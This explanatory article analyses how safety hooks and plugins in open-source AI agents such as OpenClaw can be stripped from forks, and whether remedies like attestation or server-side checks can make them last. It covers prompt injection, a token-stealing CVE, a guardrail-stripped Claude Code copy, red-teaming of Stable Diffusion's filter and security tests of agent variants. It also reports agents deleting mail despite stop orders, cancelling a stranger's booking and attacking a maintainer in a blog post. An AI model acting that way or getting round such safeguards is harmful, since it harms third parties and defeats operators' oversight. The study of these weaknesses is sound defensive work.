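# Removing safety layers from forked open-source AI agents, and whether safety hooks can be made to last

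## Open-source AI agents, safety hooks and forks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or filling in web forms. Several of the best-known agents are open source, meaning their code is published under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. An agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation, so developers often add checks that inspect an action before it runs and can stop it. Many of these checks are plugins, optional pieces of code that attach to the agent at fixed points called hooks. Anyone who copies the agent can leave the plugins out. Whether developers can still make such checks last depends on how the agent's parts fit together and who controls the machine it runs on.

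### The agent harness

A language model only generates text, so it needs other software to open a file or send an email. Since early 2026 the usual name for this software has been the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything in the agent except the model. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenClaw, and divided each into the same seven parts: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety and permission rules, the coordination of sub-agents, and the extension points where outsiders can add code.

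The agents' safety parts vary enormously in size. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and operating-system-level isolation. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines, has only limits on cost and number of steps. Yet its reported scores on a standard test of fixing software bugs are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size, so an agent can evidently do its job with hardly any safety machinery.

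### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger began it in November 2025 to message Claude, Anthropic's model, from WhatsApp. The prototype took an hour, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*. Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its version history, which starts on 24 November 2025 with Warelay, followed by Clawdis and Clawdbot. After a trademark challenge from Anthropic, the project became Moltbot for a few days in late January 2026, and then OpenClaw.

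The project grew very fast, and by 15 February it had 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code) from 600 contributors and stars from 196,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Willison. Steinberger announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

Version 2.0, formally 2026.8.1, came out in August 2026 after nearly seven weeks without a release, a long gap for a project that had shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before that. OpenClaw's announcement counts 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever merged. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* reported that some users upgraded smoothly, while others lost automations or ended up with broken installations. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain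 relevance with the 2.0 release?* was more sceptical, and pointed out that what had made OpenClaw special was by then available everywhere.

Development has continued since then, with another release in October. The OpenClaw Foundation has also presented an edition for companies, which began at OpenAI and which it now develops with Red Hat and Nvidia. This edition lets companies control and audit many agents centrally. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* describes it as not yet at version 1.0 and suitable for internal pilots, and cites the foundation's admission that many IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw altogether.

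### One request, from message to action

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw on Telegram to delete the old invoices in their downloads folder. The message arrives at the gateway, the long-running main process that holds the connections to the chat apps. The gateway assigns it to a session, the stored thread of earlier conversation. The harness then builds the prompt, which, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, combines a base text of instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, background files from the workspace, and any settings specific to the run. The prompt and the conversation then go to the model.

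The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names an available tool and gives its arguments. Here it would probably name the tool that runs shell commands and give a delete command as the argument. Before running the tool, the harness checks that the arguments are in the expected format and runs any checks that plugins have registered for this step. If no check blocks the call, the harness runs the command, which deletes the files. It then passes the command's output to the model as text, and the model either makes another tool call or writes a final reply, which the harness sends to Telegram and saves in the transcript.

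The model may run in a distant data centre, but the deletion happens on the machine where the harness runs, with the permissions of the harness's user account. By default, according to OpenClaw's documentation, shell commands run on the host machine without a confirmation prompt, and sandboxing, which would confine them to an isolated environment, is off. The documentation describes this default setup as an assistant for one trusted operator. Steinberger told CNBC in early 2026 that the software needed careful configuration to be secure and was not meant for non-technical users.

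### Safety hooks

One way to restrain an agent is to tell it what not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness saves space by replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue typed orders to stop from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt the agent. An instruction in the prompt works only as long as it stays in the text that the model receives and the model follows it, while a check written in code doesn't depend on either condition.

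Such a check goes in a hook, a named point where the harness pauses and calls any functions that other code has registered there. In a safety hook, the registered function checks an action and may block it. Many agents have hooks. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, written for developers who build on Claude, lists blocking dangerous operations first among their uses, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word. A version of OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* from before 2.0 lists more than thirty hooks, for events ranging from the arrival of a message to the installation of new plugins. At eleven of them, a function can return a decision, such as a block or a cancellation.

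The hook that matters most for safety runs just before a tool call. A function attached to it receives the tool's name, its arguments, and some context, which can include who sent the original message. The function can block the call, rewrite the arguments, or pause the run and ask a human. If it returns nothing, the call goes ahead unless another function stops it. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, these functions run one after another, highest priority first. A block is final, and the remaining functions are skipped. An explicit "do not block" counts as no decision, so it does not override another plugin's block. If nobody answers a request for approval, the call is refused. A hook can block a tool that the harness offers to the model, but it cannot add one that the harness withholds.

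Registration happens when the program starts. OpenClaw looks for plugins in a set of known places, reads the short description file that comes with each, and decides which to enable. It then loads the code of each enabled plugin and calls its registration function, through which the plugin hands over the functions it wants to attach, and the harness enters these in a central registry. In invented and much simplified code, a plugin against unwanted deletions might look like this:

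```
when plugin loads:
    harness.register(hook = "before_action",
                     function = check_deletion,
                     priority = 100)

function check_deletion(action):
    if action.tool == "delete_file"
       and action.path not inside "/scratch":
        return BLOCK("Only scratch files may be deleted.")
    return NO_DECISION
```

The first part runs once, and the second runs every time the model proposes an action. The check recognises only a tool named "delete_file", so it would miss the same deletion made through a shell command. A real plugin would have to work out from the text of the command what the command would affect. OpenClaw supplies hints about the affected paths for some well-known tools, with a warning that the hints may be incomplete. However well the function is written, it takes effect only if the harness checks its registry at the right moment and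 acts on the result.

OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* states that native plugins, whose code OpenClaw loads directly, run inside the gateway's process without a sandbox and with the same level of trust as the core. It adds that a malicious native plugin would therefore let its author run any code inside OpenClaw. A protective native plugin is likewise not isolated from the core or from other plugins in the process. Safety checks can also be placed in the core or outside the process.

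### Forks and licences

A fork is an independent copy of a codebase that its holder can change and distribute. The project it was copied from is called the upstream. Most forks are harmless and short-lived. On GitHub, contributors usually start by making a fork, then change it and offer the change to the upstream project as a pull request. Other forks are developed separately because their holders want a feature that the upstream maintainers will not accept, or a product under another name.

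OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software for any purpose, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence does not require anyone to keep a particular feature, so it permits forks that remove safety checks. Stricter "copyleft" open-source licences require people who distribute a modified version to offer its source code too, but they still let people modify the software.

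A fork starts as a copy of a project at one moment. It gets later upstream changes only if its holder merges them, and every local change makes merging harder, because upstream may have rewritten the same lines. With a project as busy as OpenClaw, the two versions diverge quickly. A fork taken just before work on 2.0 began, and never updated, would lack about half of all the changes OpenClaw had merged by August 2026, including any security fixes among them. The upstream maintainers cannot push those fixes into someone else's copy, and often they will not know it exists, since a fork can be kept on a private machine.

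### Open code, open weights and hosted models

The open-source code for an agent includes the harness but not the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the company that trained it decides separately whether to release them. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the operator of an OpenClaw installation that uses Claude can rewrite every line of the harness but can reach the model only by sending requests to a provider's servers. The provider receives the text of each request and can refuse to answer it or close the operator's account.

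When a developer does publish the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it on their own machine. They can also train it further, which changes how it behaves. The harness can then send requests to the local model without going through an outside company. Open-weight models are often run locally, but many companies also host them as a paid service, and customers of those services still send their requests to someone else's computer.

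OpenClaw works with either arrangement. During installation, version 2.0 checks the computer for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a credential that identifies a program to a provider) or a local model. InfoQ regards this independence from any one model, together with self-hosting, as OpenClaw's main architectural distinction, and notes that it leaves users responsible for more of the security configuration. A user can therefore keep the same harness and plugins while switching from a hosted model, whose provider could cut off access, to a local model that nobody else can reach.

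### Who is involved

Several parties share control over an agent of this kind. The upstream maintainers, who for OpenClaw are the foundation and the developers who approve changes, decide what goes into the original project. A plugin author writes an add-on, often without any formal tie to the project. The operator, a person or organisation, runs the agent, controls the machine it runs on and decides which plugins load. OpenClaw's security model treats anyone who can modify the program's stored state or configuration on the host as a trusted operator. The user gives the agent its tasks. On a home computer the operator and the user are usually the same person, as in the case of Yue, who was also the person harmed. In a company they are often different people, and the operator may want checks that the user would rather do without.

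An agent can also affect third parties, who neither run it nor use it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier research between threats to an agent and threats through an agent. Third parties face threats through the agent, as in two incidents that Willison collected. In one, from August 2026, an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was working on an Australian gym's booking site and found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this on the first person on the waiting list. The cancellation succeeded and moved the agent's user from fourth place to third.

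In the other case, from February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice. An operator could easily have prompted the post, so it is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own, and Willison notes this doubt. Shambaugh had no say over which checks the agent ran with, and at first he could not find out who operated it.

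## What a fork-and-strip attack is and why it works

In a fork-and-strip attack, someone copies an agent's code, removes one or more of its safeguards, and runs the result or gives it to other people. The attacker is either the agent's own operator or a distributor who supplies copies to operators. The attack works because this person controls the source code, so they don't need to exploit a bug or trick the language model. They can leave out a safety plugin or edit the core to remove a check.

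The simplest test for whether a fork has been stripped is to compare it with the version it came from. A fork is stripped if, under the same settings, it carries out any action that the original would have blocked or held for approval. Deleting a plugin can have this effect, and so can changing the plugin to approve everything. Programmers change safety code for many reasons, but their motives don't affect the result of the test. A fork that stops blocking something harmless also counts as stripped, so how dangerous a stripped fork is depends on which actions it now allows.

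"Fork-and-strip" is a descriptive name that no research paper appears to use. The closest established term is the man-at-the-end attack. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) defines this as an attack by people who fully control the systems on which they attack the software, and who can alter both the stored program and its internal state as it runs. They may want to bypass a licence check, cheat in a game or extract a secret key, according to *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023). They often start with a compiled program and have to use tools such as debuggers and decompilers to work out how it functions. The operator of an open-source agent can skip that stage because the developers have published the source code and usually documented the hooks.

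Fork-and-strip is an attack to the extent that the operator defeats a check the developers added to protect somebody, possibly a third party, although the licence permits it and the operator doesn't break into anything. A researcher who strips an agent on an isolated test machine takes the same technical steps without harming anyone.

### The argument in four premises

Four premises explain why the attack works:

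1. Anyone may copy and change the agent's code.
2. The safeguard runs on a machine that the operator controls.
3. The agent still works without the safeguard.
4. Nobody whose cooperation the agent needs checks for the safeguard.

The conclusion is that the safeguard binds only those who choose to keep it.

Suppose an operator doesn't want the safeguard. The first premise lets them make a version without it, and because they control the machine, they can run that version instead of the original. By the third premise, it does the work they want, and by the fourth, no provider, website or other party turns it away for lacking the safeguard. The operator now has a working agent without the safeguard, which took an edit and will take some extra work whenever they merge changes from upstream. Any operator can do the same, regardless of who they are or why they object, so the safeguard restrains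 only those who leave it in.

Operators like Summer Yue, who wanted the agent to wait for permission, don't want to remove a check that makes it wait. The argument gives them no reason to go without one, so it doesn't show that safeguards are useless.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition*, a widely used standard for what counts as open source, requires licences to allow modifications and derived works, and rules out restrictions on particular fields of use. A licence that prohibited the removal of safety checks would fail this standard. Even under such a licence, an operator willing to break it could still edit the files.

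OpenClaw's developers openly accept the second premise. Their *Security trust model* describes the approval prompts for shell commands as guardrails for operator intent, which can stop a command that the operator didn't mean to allow. The developers recommend sandboxing and separate machines to anyone who needs a stronger boundary. They also regard the default of running commands without a prompt as a deliberate choice, not a vulnerability in itself.

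More ambitious designs rest on the same assumption. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms, treats the model as untrusted and places a reference monitor outside it to permit or reject each action. But the host's operating system, the monitor and the policy are all trusted, and an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) proposes controls that no input to the agent can disable, but it also treats the operator's infrastructure as trusted and concedes that an operator who signs a malicious policy "is not stopped by the architecture". Trusting the operator is sensible when the aim is to protect them from a misbehaving agent, but it leaves no protection against an operator who wants the agent to misbehave.

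The third premise follows from how hooks usually work. If the registry is empty, the harness runs the tool, just as it would if a plugin had allowed the call. OpenClaw's default installation also supports the premise, since it works without the sandbox or the approval prompts.

Developers can make an agent depend on a safeguard, as OpenClaw does in places. If the operator requires a command to run in a sandbox but has not set one up, the command fails instead of running on the host, though the operator can withdraw the requirement. The dependence is stronger in OpenClaw's cloud workers, disposable machines that do a session's coding work. A worker holds no lasting credentials for the model and reaches it only through the gateway, so someone who tampered with the worker would still have to go through the gateway. This doesn't restrain the operator, who also owns the gateway, but it would be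 a real obstacle if somebody else owned it.

The fourth premise is that outside parties usually cannot tell whether an agent's safety hooks are running. Most agents need a model provider, a chat service or some websites, but these parties see only the agent's requests, which usually look the same whether or not a hook approved them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for someone who chats with an agent on another person's server. The developer may advertise a guardrail, but the user cannot verify that it runs. A model provider can still close an account because of what the requests contain, but an agent that has lost its safeguards and sends ordinary-looking requests would not trigger this.

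The fourth premise holds more easily when an agent relies on fewer outside parties. An agent that uses a local model to work on local files may rely on none, and then the premise holds whatever checks providers and websites introduce.

A remedy has to make at least one of the premises false, or at least less true:

| Premise | What would make it false | Remedies aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone may copy and change the code | A licence forbids the change, or the change is very difficult | Restrictive licences, unpublished code, tamper resistance |
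| 2. The safeguard runs on the operator's machine | The safeguard runs where the operator cannot alter it | Checks on someone else's server, trusted execution environments |
| 3. The agent works without the safeguard | Removing the safeguard breaks the agent | Checks woven into the platform core, checks that hold something the agent needs |
| 4. Nobody the agent needs checks for the safeguard | A party the agent needs refuses agents without it | Remote attestation, conditions set by model providers and online services |

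Some of these remedies are weaker than the table suggests. The platform core is part of the fork, so an operator who can remove a plugin can also rewrite the core, though this may be harder. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor or cloud machine, protects the program inside it, but the operator decides whether to use one. The second premise therefore holds in practice until someone the agent depends on requires such an environment, which also makes the fourth premise false. Remote attestation also has no effect until someone asks for the proof it provides.

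The premises can also hold to different degrees. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* describes protections such as obfuscation, which makes code hard to read, as ways to delay an attack and make it too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than to stop attackers completely. If removing a check took a month of skilled work, some operators would give up, though the conclusion would still hold for the rest. An open-source project is harder to protect this way because its developers want strangers to be able to read and change the code.

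### Attacks that resemble it

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides misuse by malicious actors into two categories, deploying their own agents and hijacking agents that other people operate. Stripping a fork for a harmful purpose belongs to the first category. Several better-known attacks involve hijacking, but can leave an agent in much the same condition as a stripped fork.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The outsider needs no access to the agent's code or machine. *Owner-Harm* (2026) gives a formal definition that brings out the contrast. The owner is whoever deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and answers for its actions. The agent's actions harm the owner if they cause

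$$U_O(s') < U_O(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the state of the world before the actions, $s'$ the state afterwards, and $U_O$ the value of each state to the owner. Prompt injection is the paper's model for indirect harm, in which an adversary manipulates the agent into producing the harmful actions. An owner who strips a fork and uses it successfully would normally be better off afterwards, with $U_O(s')$ greater than $U_O(s_0)$. By this definition no harm to the owner has taken place, even if the agent has just emptied someone else's bank account.

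Prompt injection can also turn safeguards off. In April 2026 OpenClaw published an advisory about a flaw that let a manipulated model change settings reserved for the operator, including those that control the sandbox and which plugins load. The developers fixed it in version 2026.4.20 and went further in version 2026.4.23, replacing the list of settings the agent could not change with a short list of those it could. According to the advisory for the second fix, published in the vulnerability database OSV (2026), OpenClaw does not treat the model as trusted, and the check on settings changes is the boundary between model and operator. The operator can still change any of the settings.

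A malicious plugin adds harmful code to an agent, usually without the operator's knowledge. In OpenClaw, it has the same trust as the core. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs community add-ons automatically. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an experiment in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could do this through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of downloadable skills. Vetting the registry would help these victims, who want a sound agent, but it wouldn't stop an operator from removing safety code.

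CVE-2026-25253, a vulnerability in OpenClaw from early 2026, comes closer to fork-and-strip because an outsider could use it to switch off a victim's controls. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw's browser-based control page trusted an address in a link and sent the operator's stored access token there. If the operator clicked a link prepared by an attacker, the attacker got the token and operator-level access to the gateway. The attacker could then change the sandbox and tool policies and run commands on the victim's machine. Restricting the gateway to connections from its own machine didn't prevent this, because the attacker could reach it through the victim's browser.

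The developers released a fix on 30 January, according to The Hacker News (2026), and operators now have to confirm a new address before the control page uses it. An agent whose policies an attacker had changed in this way might have behaved exactly like a stripped fork, but its operator was the victim and had every reason to install the update. No update can stop fork-and-strip, because the attacker decides whether to install it.

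A safeguard may also run exactly as written and still let something harmful through. In a jailbreak, someone words a request or response so that the guardrail, which is often a language model too, misjudges it. Jin and colleagues note that a malicious developer can attack an open-source guardrail this way. In their example, a financial news agent misleads users with false advice but can still truthfully prove that its guardrail ran. Their verification system detects even a one-line change to the guardrail's code, but a jailbreak doesn't change the code. Preventing jailbreaks therefore requires a better guardrail, because stronger proof that the existing one ran would not help.

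The last of these related attacks changes the model. A model's refusals come from its training and are stored in its weights, so they don't depend on the harness. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times removed these refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the model then answered questions it had previously refused. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers ran a standard set of simulated attacks on a range of open-weight models and found similar weaknesses.

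Refusals and safety hooks are separate layers. An operator who strips the hooks from the harness but keeps a hosted model will still encounter the model's refusals, and an intact harness will still check an altered model's tool calls. An operator with open-source code and a local open-weight model can remove both layers, and the same four premises apply to the weights almost word for word.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

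An operator can sometimes get the same effect with less effort by turning off an optional safeguard in the settings. This is not a fork-and-strip attack, because the operator hasn't copied or changed any code. The same argument applies, except that its first premise is replaced by the fact that the developers supplied a switch. OpenClaw operators don't even need to change a setting to run without its sandbox and command approvals. A remedy that only restricted forks would not affect any of these operators.

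Companies often have a good reason to remove the original checks because they prefer their own. OpenClaw allows this for sandboxes. A company that already runs OpenShell, another sandboxing system, can use it through a plugin. Suppose a company forks an agent and replaces its deletion check with a stricter one. If the new check blocks everything the old one did, the fork is not stripped. If it blocks more deletions but lets out some messages that the original would have held back, the fork is improved on deletions but stripped on messages.

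Outsiders would find it hard to tell a company's stricter check from a saboteur's empty one. The verification that Jin and colleagues propose compares a fingerprint of the running program with a fingerprint of the expected one. Any change produces a mismatch, so both checks would fail. To accept the company's version, a verifier would need a list of acceptable alternatives, and somebody would have to judge which guardrails belonged on it. Jin and colleagues would leave this to the research community, through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing.

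A neglected fork differs from a stripped one because its holder has removed nothing. CVE-2026-25253 affects every version before the January fix, so a fork taken earlier and never updated probably still has the flaw. All its safeguards may be in place, but an outsider can turn them off. This is negligence, and a warning may be enough to correct it. A harder case is someone who deliberately forks an old version because they dislike a check that upstream has since added. Their fork lacks a safeguard that the current release has, but it doesn't meet the definition of a stripped fork, which uses the copied version as the standard. The four premises explain this operator's success as well as they explain the success of someone who strips a fork.

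Someone can also write a new agent from scratch. blocmates' *The Claw Wars*, a list of OpenClaw spin-offs, includes MimiClaw, an assistant written in C that connects Telegram to Claude, runs on a five-dollar chip and has 99% less code than OpenClaw. Such a rewrite is not a fork, and it contains only the checks its author chose to write. This makes the first premise less important than it looks. If OpenClaw's developers stopped publishing their code, people who wanted an agent without safeguards could build a small one or continue from a copy they already had. They would lose features, but for some purposes they might not need them.

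### Willing operators and deceived users

A distributor may pass a stripped fork to people who believe it is the original. The distributor is then the attacker, and the attack relies on deception, which the basic fork-and-strip attack doesn't need. The people who install the copy control their own machines and could restore the safeguard, but they don't know it is missing. The Open Source Definition allows a licence to require that changed versions carry a different name or version number. The MIT licence has no such requirement, and a dishonest distributor could ignore one anyway.

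Other deceived users talk to an agent that someone else runs and rely on that person's account of its safeguards. Jin and colleagues designed their system for this situation, in which a negligent or malicious developer skips the guardrail or runs a modified version of it. They consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit, because the prompts and other details are trade secrets. They also don't expect to find an auditor whom everyone trusts when agents operate across many platforms.

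Tamper evidence may be all that deceived users need, because what they lack is information. Someone who learns that a download differs from the upstream release can delete it, and someone who learns that an online agent can't prove which guardrail it runs can go elsewhere. Willing operators removed the safeguard themselves, so evidence of the removal helps only other people. It restrains the operator only if those people can withhold something the operator needs. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* describes a design in which third parties who hold the operator's public key can detect that the operator has signed a malicious policy. Preventing this would require a scheme in which several parties must agree, which the designers plan but have not yet built.

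An operator can remove an agent's safety layer without telling the users. For example, a company might advertise a safety filter on its customer-service agent and quietly disable it to save money. Proof of which filter ran would help any customer who asked for it, and if enough asked, the company might decide the filter was worth its cost. Third parties such as Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, have no chance to ask for proof. They depend on a website, model provider or other intermediary to refuse the agent on their behalf.

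## Stripped and altered forks on record

If the four premises hold, people should begin altering an agent's safeguards soon after its code becomes available. This happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Claude Code is not open source, and its source code leaked through a packaging mistake, but the copies that followed show which safeguards a fork can remove and which it cannot change.

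### The Claude Code leak

Companies that want to keep source code private usually publish their programs in a scrambled form that computers can run but people struggle to read. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 March 2026 with an extra file that let people unscramble its code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found the file and published the code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but by then people had forked the code more than 40,000 times. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as blaming human error, not a security breach. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of the program in February 2025.

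Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. Jenkins (2026) puts the number of notices at 8,100. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some hit legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which doesn't contain the leaked source. One of these forks belonged to a developer who had only edited a skill. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that this was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

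A programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages. The programmer said this was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). *Claude's code* (2026), a notice from the University of Hong Kong, describes a rewritten version as the fastest-downloaded repository ever on GitHub.

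Anthropic could demand the removal of copies under copyright law, an option OpenClaw's maintainers lack because the MIT licence permits copying. This worked on a public website whose owner responds to legal requests, but it could do little about copies on private machines, and the rewrite was an attempt to avoid copyright claims altogether. Keeping the code unpublished had protected Claude Code's harness from this kind of alteration until Anthropic made a packaging error.

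### What the altered copies lost and kept

One widely shared copy of the leaked Claude Code source was advertised as having its "security-prompt guardrails stripped". Verdent, which makes a rival coding agent, compared this description with the copy's documentation of its changes. The copy doesn't send the usage and error reports (telemetry) that Claude Code normally sends to its maker. It turns on 54 of the 88 experimental features in the leaked code and lets the user choose among several model providers. According to Verdent, the missing guardrails are instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's prompt in certain contexts.

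All of these lived in the client, the part of the system that runs on the user's machine. The leak did not include the model's weights or Anthropic's server software. A modified client therefore has very different powers over the different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a modified client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | User's machine | Delete or rewrite them |
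| Telemetry | User's machine | Stop sending it |
| Permission checks before an action | User's machine | Remove them |
| The model's trained refusals | Weights on the provider's servers | Send different text, or switch to another model |
| The provider's checks on requests and accounts | Provider's servers | Switch to another provider |

Someone who uses the altered copy with Claude still needs an account and sends every request to a company that can refuse it. A provider that can recognise its own client might also reject an altered one. Removing telemetry doesn't unblock any action by itself, but it deprives Anthropic of information that might have helped it notice misuse.

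Verdent concludes that the model's behaviour is "not meaningfully different" in the altered copy. The weights are the same, but the claim about behaviour is probably too strong. Anthropic presumably added the instructions because they changed what Claude did in some situations, and Verdent reports no test of the copy with and without them. Verdent also doesn't say whether the copy kept Claude Code's permission checks, which were part of the leaked code. If the copy lost only some instructions to the model, the harness would still stop the same tool calls as before, and the copy would be a stripped fork mostly in name.

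Like any fork, the copy also gets none of the original's later security fixes unless somebody adds them, which its description didn't mention. Some of the experimental features may also have been unfinished, and users were running them before Anthropic had decided they were ready.

The clearest victims in Verdent's account are people who went looking for the leaked code. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found repositories that were presented as copies of it but contained malware, including a program that steals credentials. Neither Verdent nor Nolan describes anyone using an altered copy of Claude Code to harm others.

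The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. An outsider harmed by an agent sees a message, a login or a deleted file, and usually can't tell which version of the harness produced it. Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, at first couldn't even find out who was running the agent that attacked him. If a stripped fork on a private machine did damage, victims and reporters might blame the model, a hacker or an ordinary OpenClaw installation.

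### An older case: Stable Diffusion's filter

Developers of image generators faced the same problem four years earlier. In August 2022, Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, with open weights and code. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the release included a safety filter the developers had added only three days before.

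The filter runs after the model has made a picture and before the user sees it. A separate program, CLIP, turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$ that represents its content. The filter compares this list with 17 stored lists $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each representing a forbidden concept, and blacks out the picture if

$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

The cosine is higher when two lists point in more similar directions, and $t_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$. When a picture resembles one of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the filter lowers the thresholds, which makes it stricter.

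Stability AI's developers had published the lists of numbers but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by trying large numbers of likely words. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter let through violence and gore. It also missed some sexual images. In one example, when Rando and colleagues added unrelated detail to a request for a sexual image, the result got past the filter about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, which suggests one reason a user with innocent purposes might want to remove it.

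This is structurally very close to a safety hook. The check runs after the model has made the picture, and the model doesn't need the check to make the next one. Anyone running the code on their own computer could leave the check out. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably do far more to prevent unsafe uses than any output filter, because the model itself would then be less able to produce such images.

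The filter has survived in the official software library. In October 2026, *SCALE* (2026), a paper on image generation that used Stable Diffusion 1.5, listed it as a safeguard that the library applies by default. Users who stay with the defaults have therefore kept the filter, including its faults, for four years, while anyone who didn't want it could run the model without it.

Stability AI tightened content limits in Stable Diffusion 2.0, including limits on explicit images. Artnet News predicted at the time that third-party releases would soon remove them, since the model was open. Meanwhile, people were already using open-source image models and related techniques to produce child sexual abuse material, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, written with the child-protection organisation Thorn. A case study in Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework*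 (2024) examines this misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and describes offenders training open models further on existing abuse images.

Such training goes well beyond deleting a filter, so the missing filter isn't the only cause. But the filter was set to be strictest about sexual images of children, and people who made them had to remove it, get around it or rely on its mistakes. IEEE Spectrum (2024) reported that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, no longer hosts version 1.5. This makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

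### Six versions of OpenClaw

Most altered forks of OpenClaw were made as products, not as attacks. Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five of these alongside the original in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the course of a cyberattack, from scouting a network to stealing or destroying data, and counted how often each agent carried out the harmful step. They ran the original with two different models.

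| Agent | Company behind the version | Successful attacks out of 205 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 | 16% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | (original) | 40 | 20% |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | (original) | 50 | 24% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 | 30% |
| KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 84 | 41% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 102 | 50% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 113 | 55% |

The harnesses ran on different models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 for QClaw and GLM-4.6V for AutoClaw, so these results don't rank the harnesses themselves. The useful comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw on the same model, Kimi K2.5. Changing the harness added 34 successful attacks, while changing the model inside OpenClaw from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5 added 10.

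Some of these "attacks" are mild, such as displaying a computer's network settings, which administrators do every day. All the agents were weak against requests of this sort. The gap between the two harnesses remains without the two categories that consist mainly of gathering information. OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 then fails in 24 of 162 cases and KimiClaw in 50. The largest difference was in moving from one machine to others on the same network, where attacks succeeded in 1 of 12 cases on OpenClaw and 8 of 12 on KimiClaw.

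Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, and suggest that KimiClaw connects tools more deeply, carries multi-step tasks further and is more permissive when it runs. They don't report that Moonshot removed a check. KimiClaw has one that OpenClaw lacks, a list of forbidden terms that stops some messages before they reach the agent. None of the 15 attempts to send data out of KimiClaw succeeded, while three succeeded on OpenClaw. A fork can therefore become less safe overall because it does more, even if its developers add protections.

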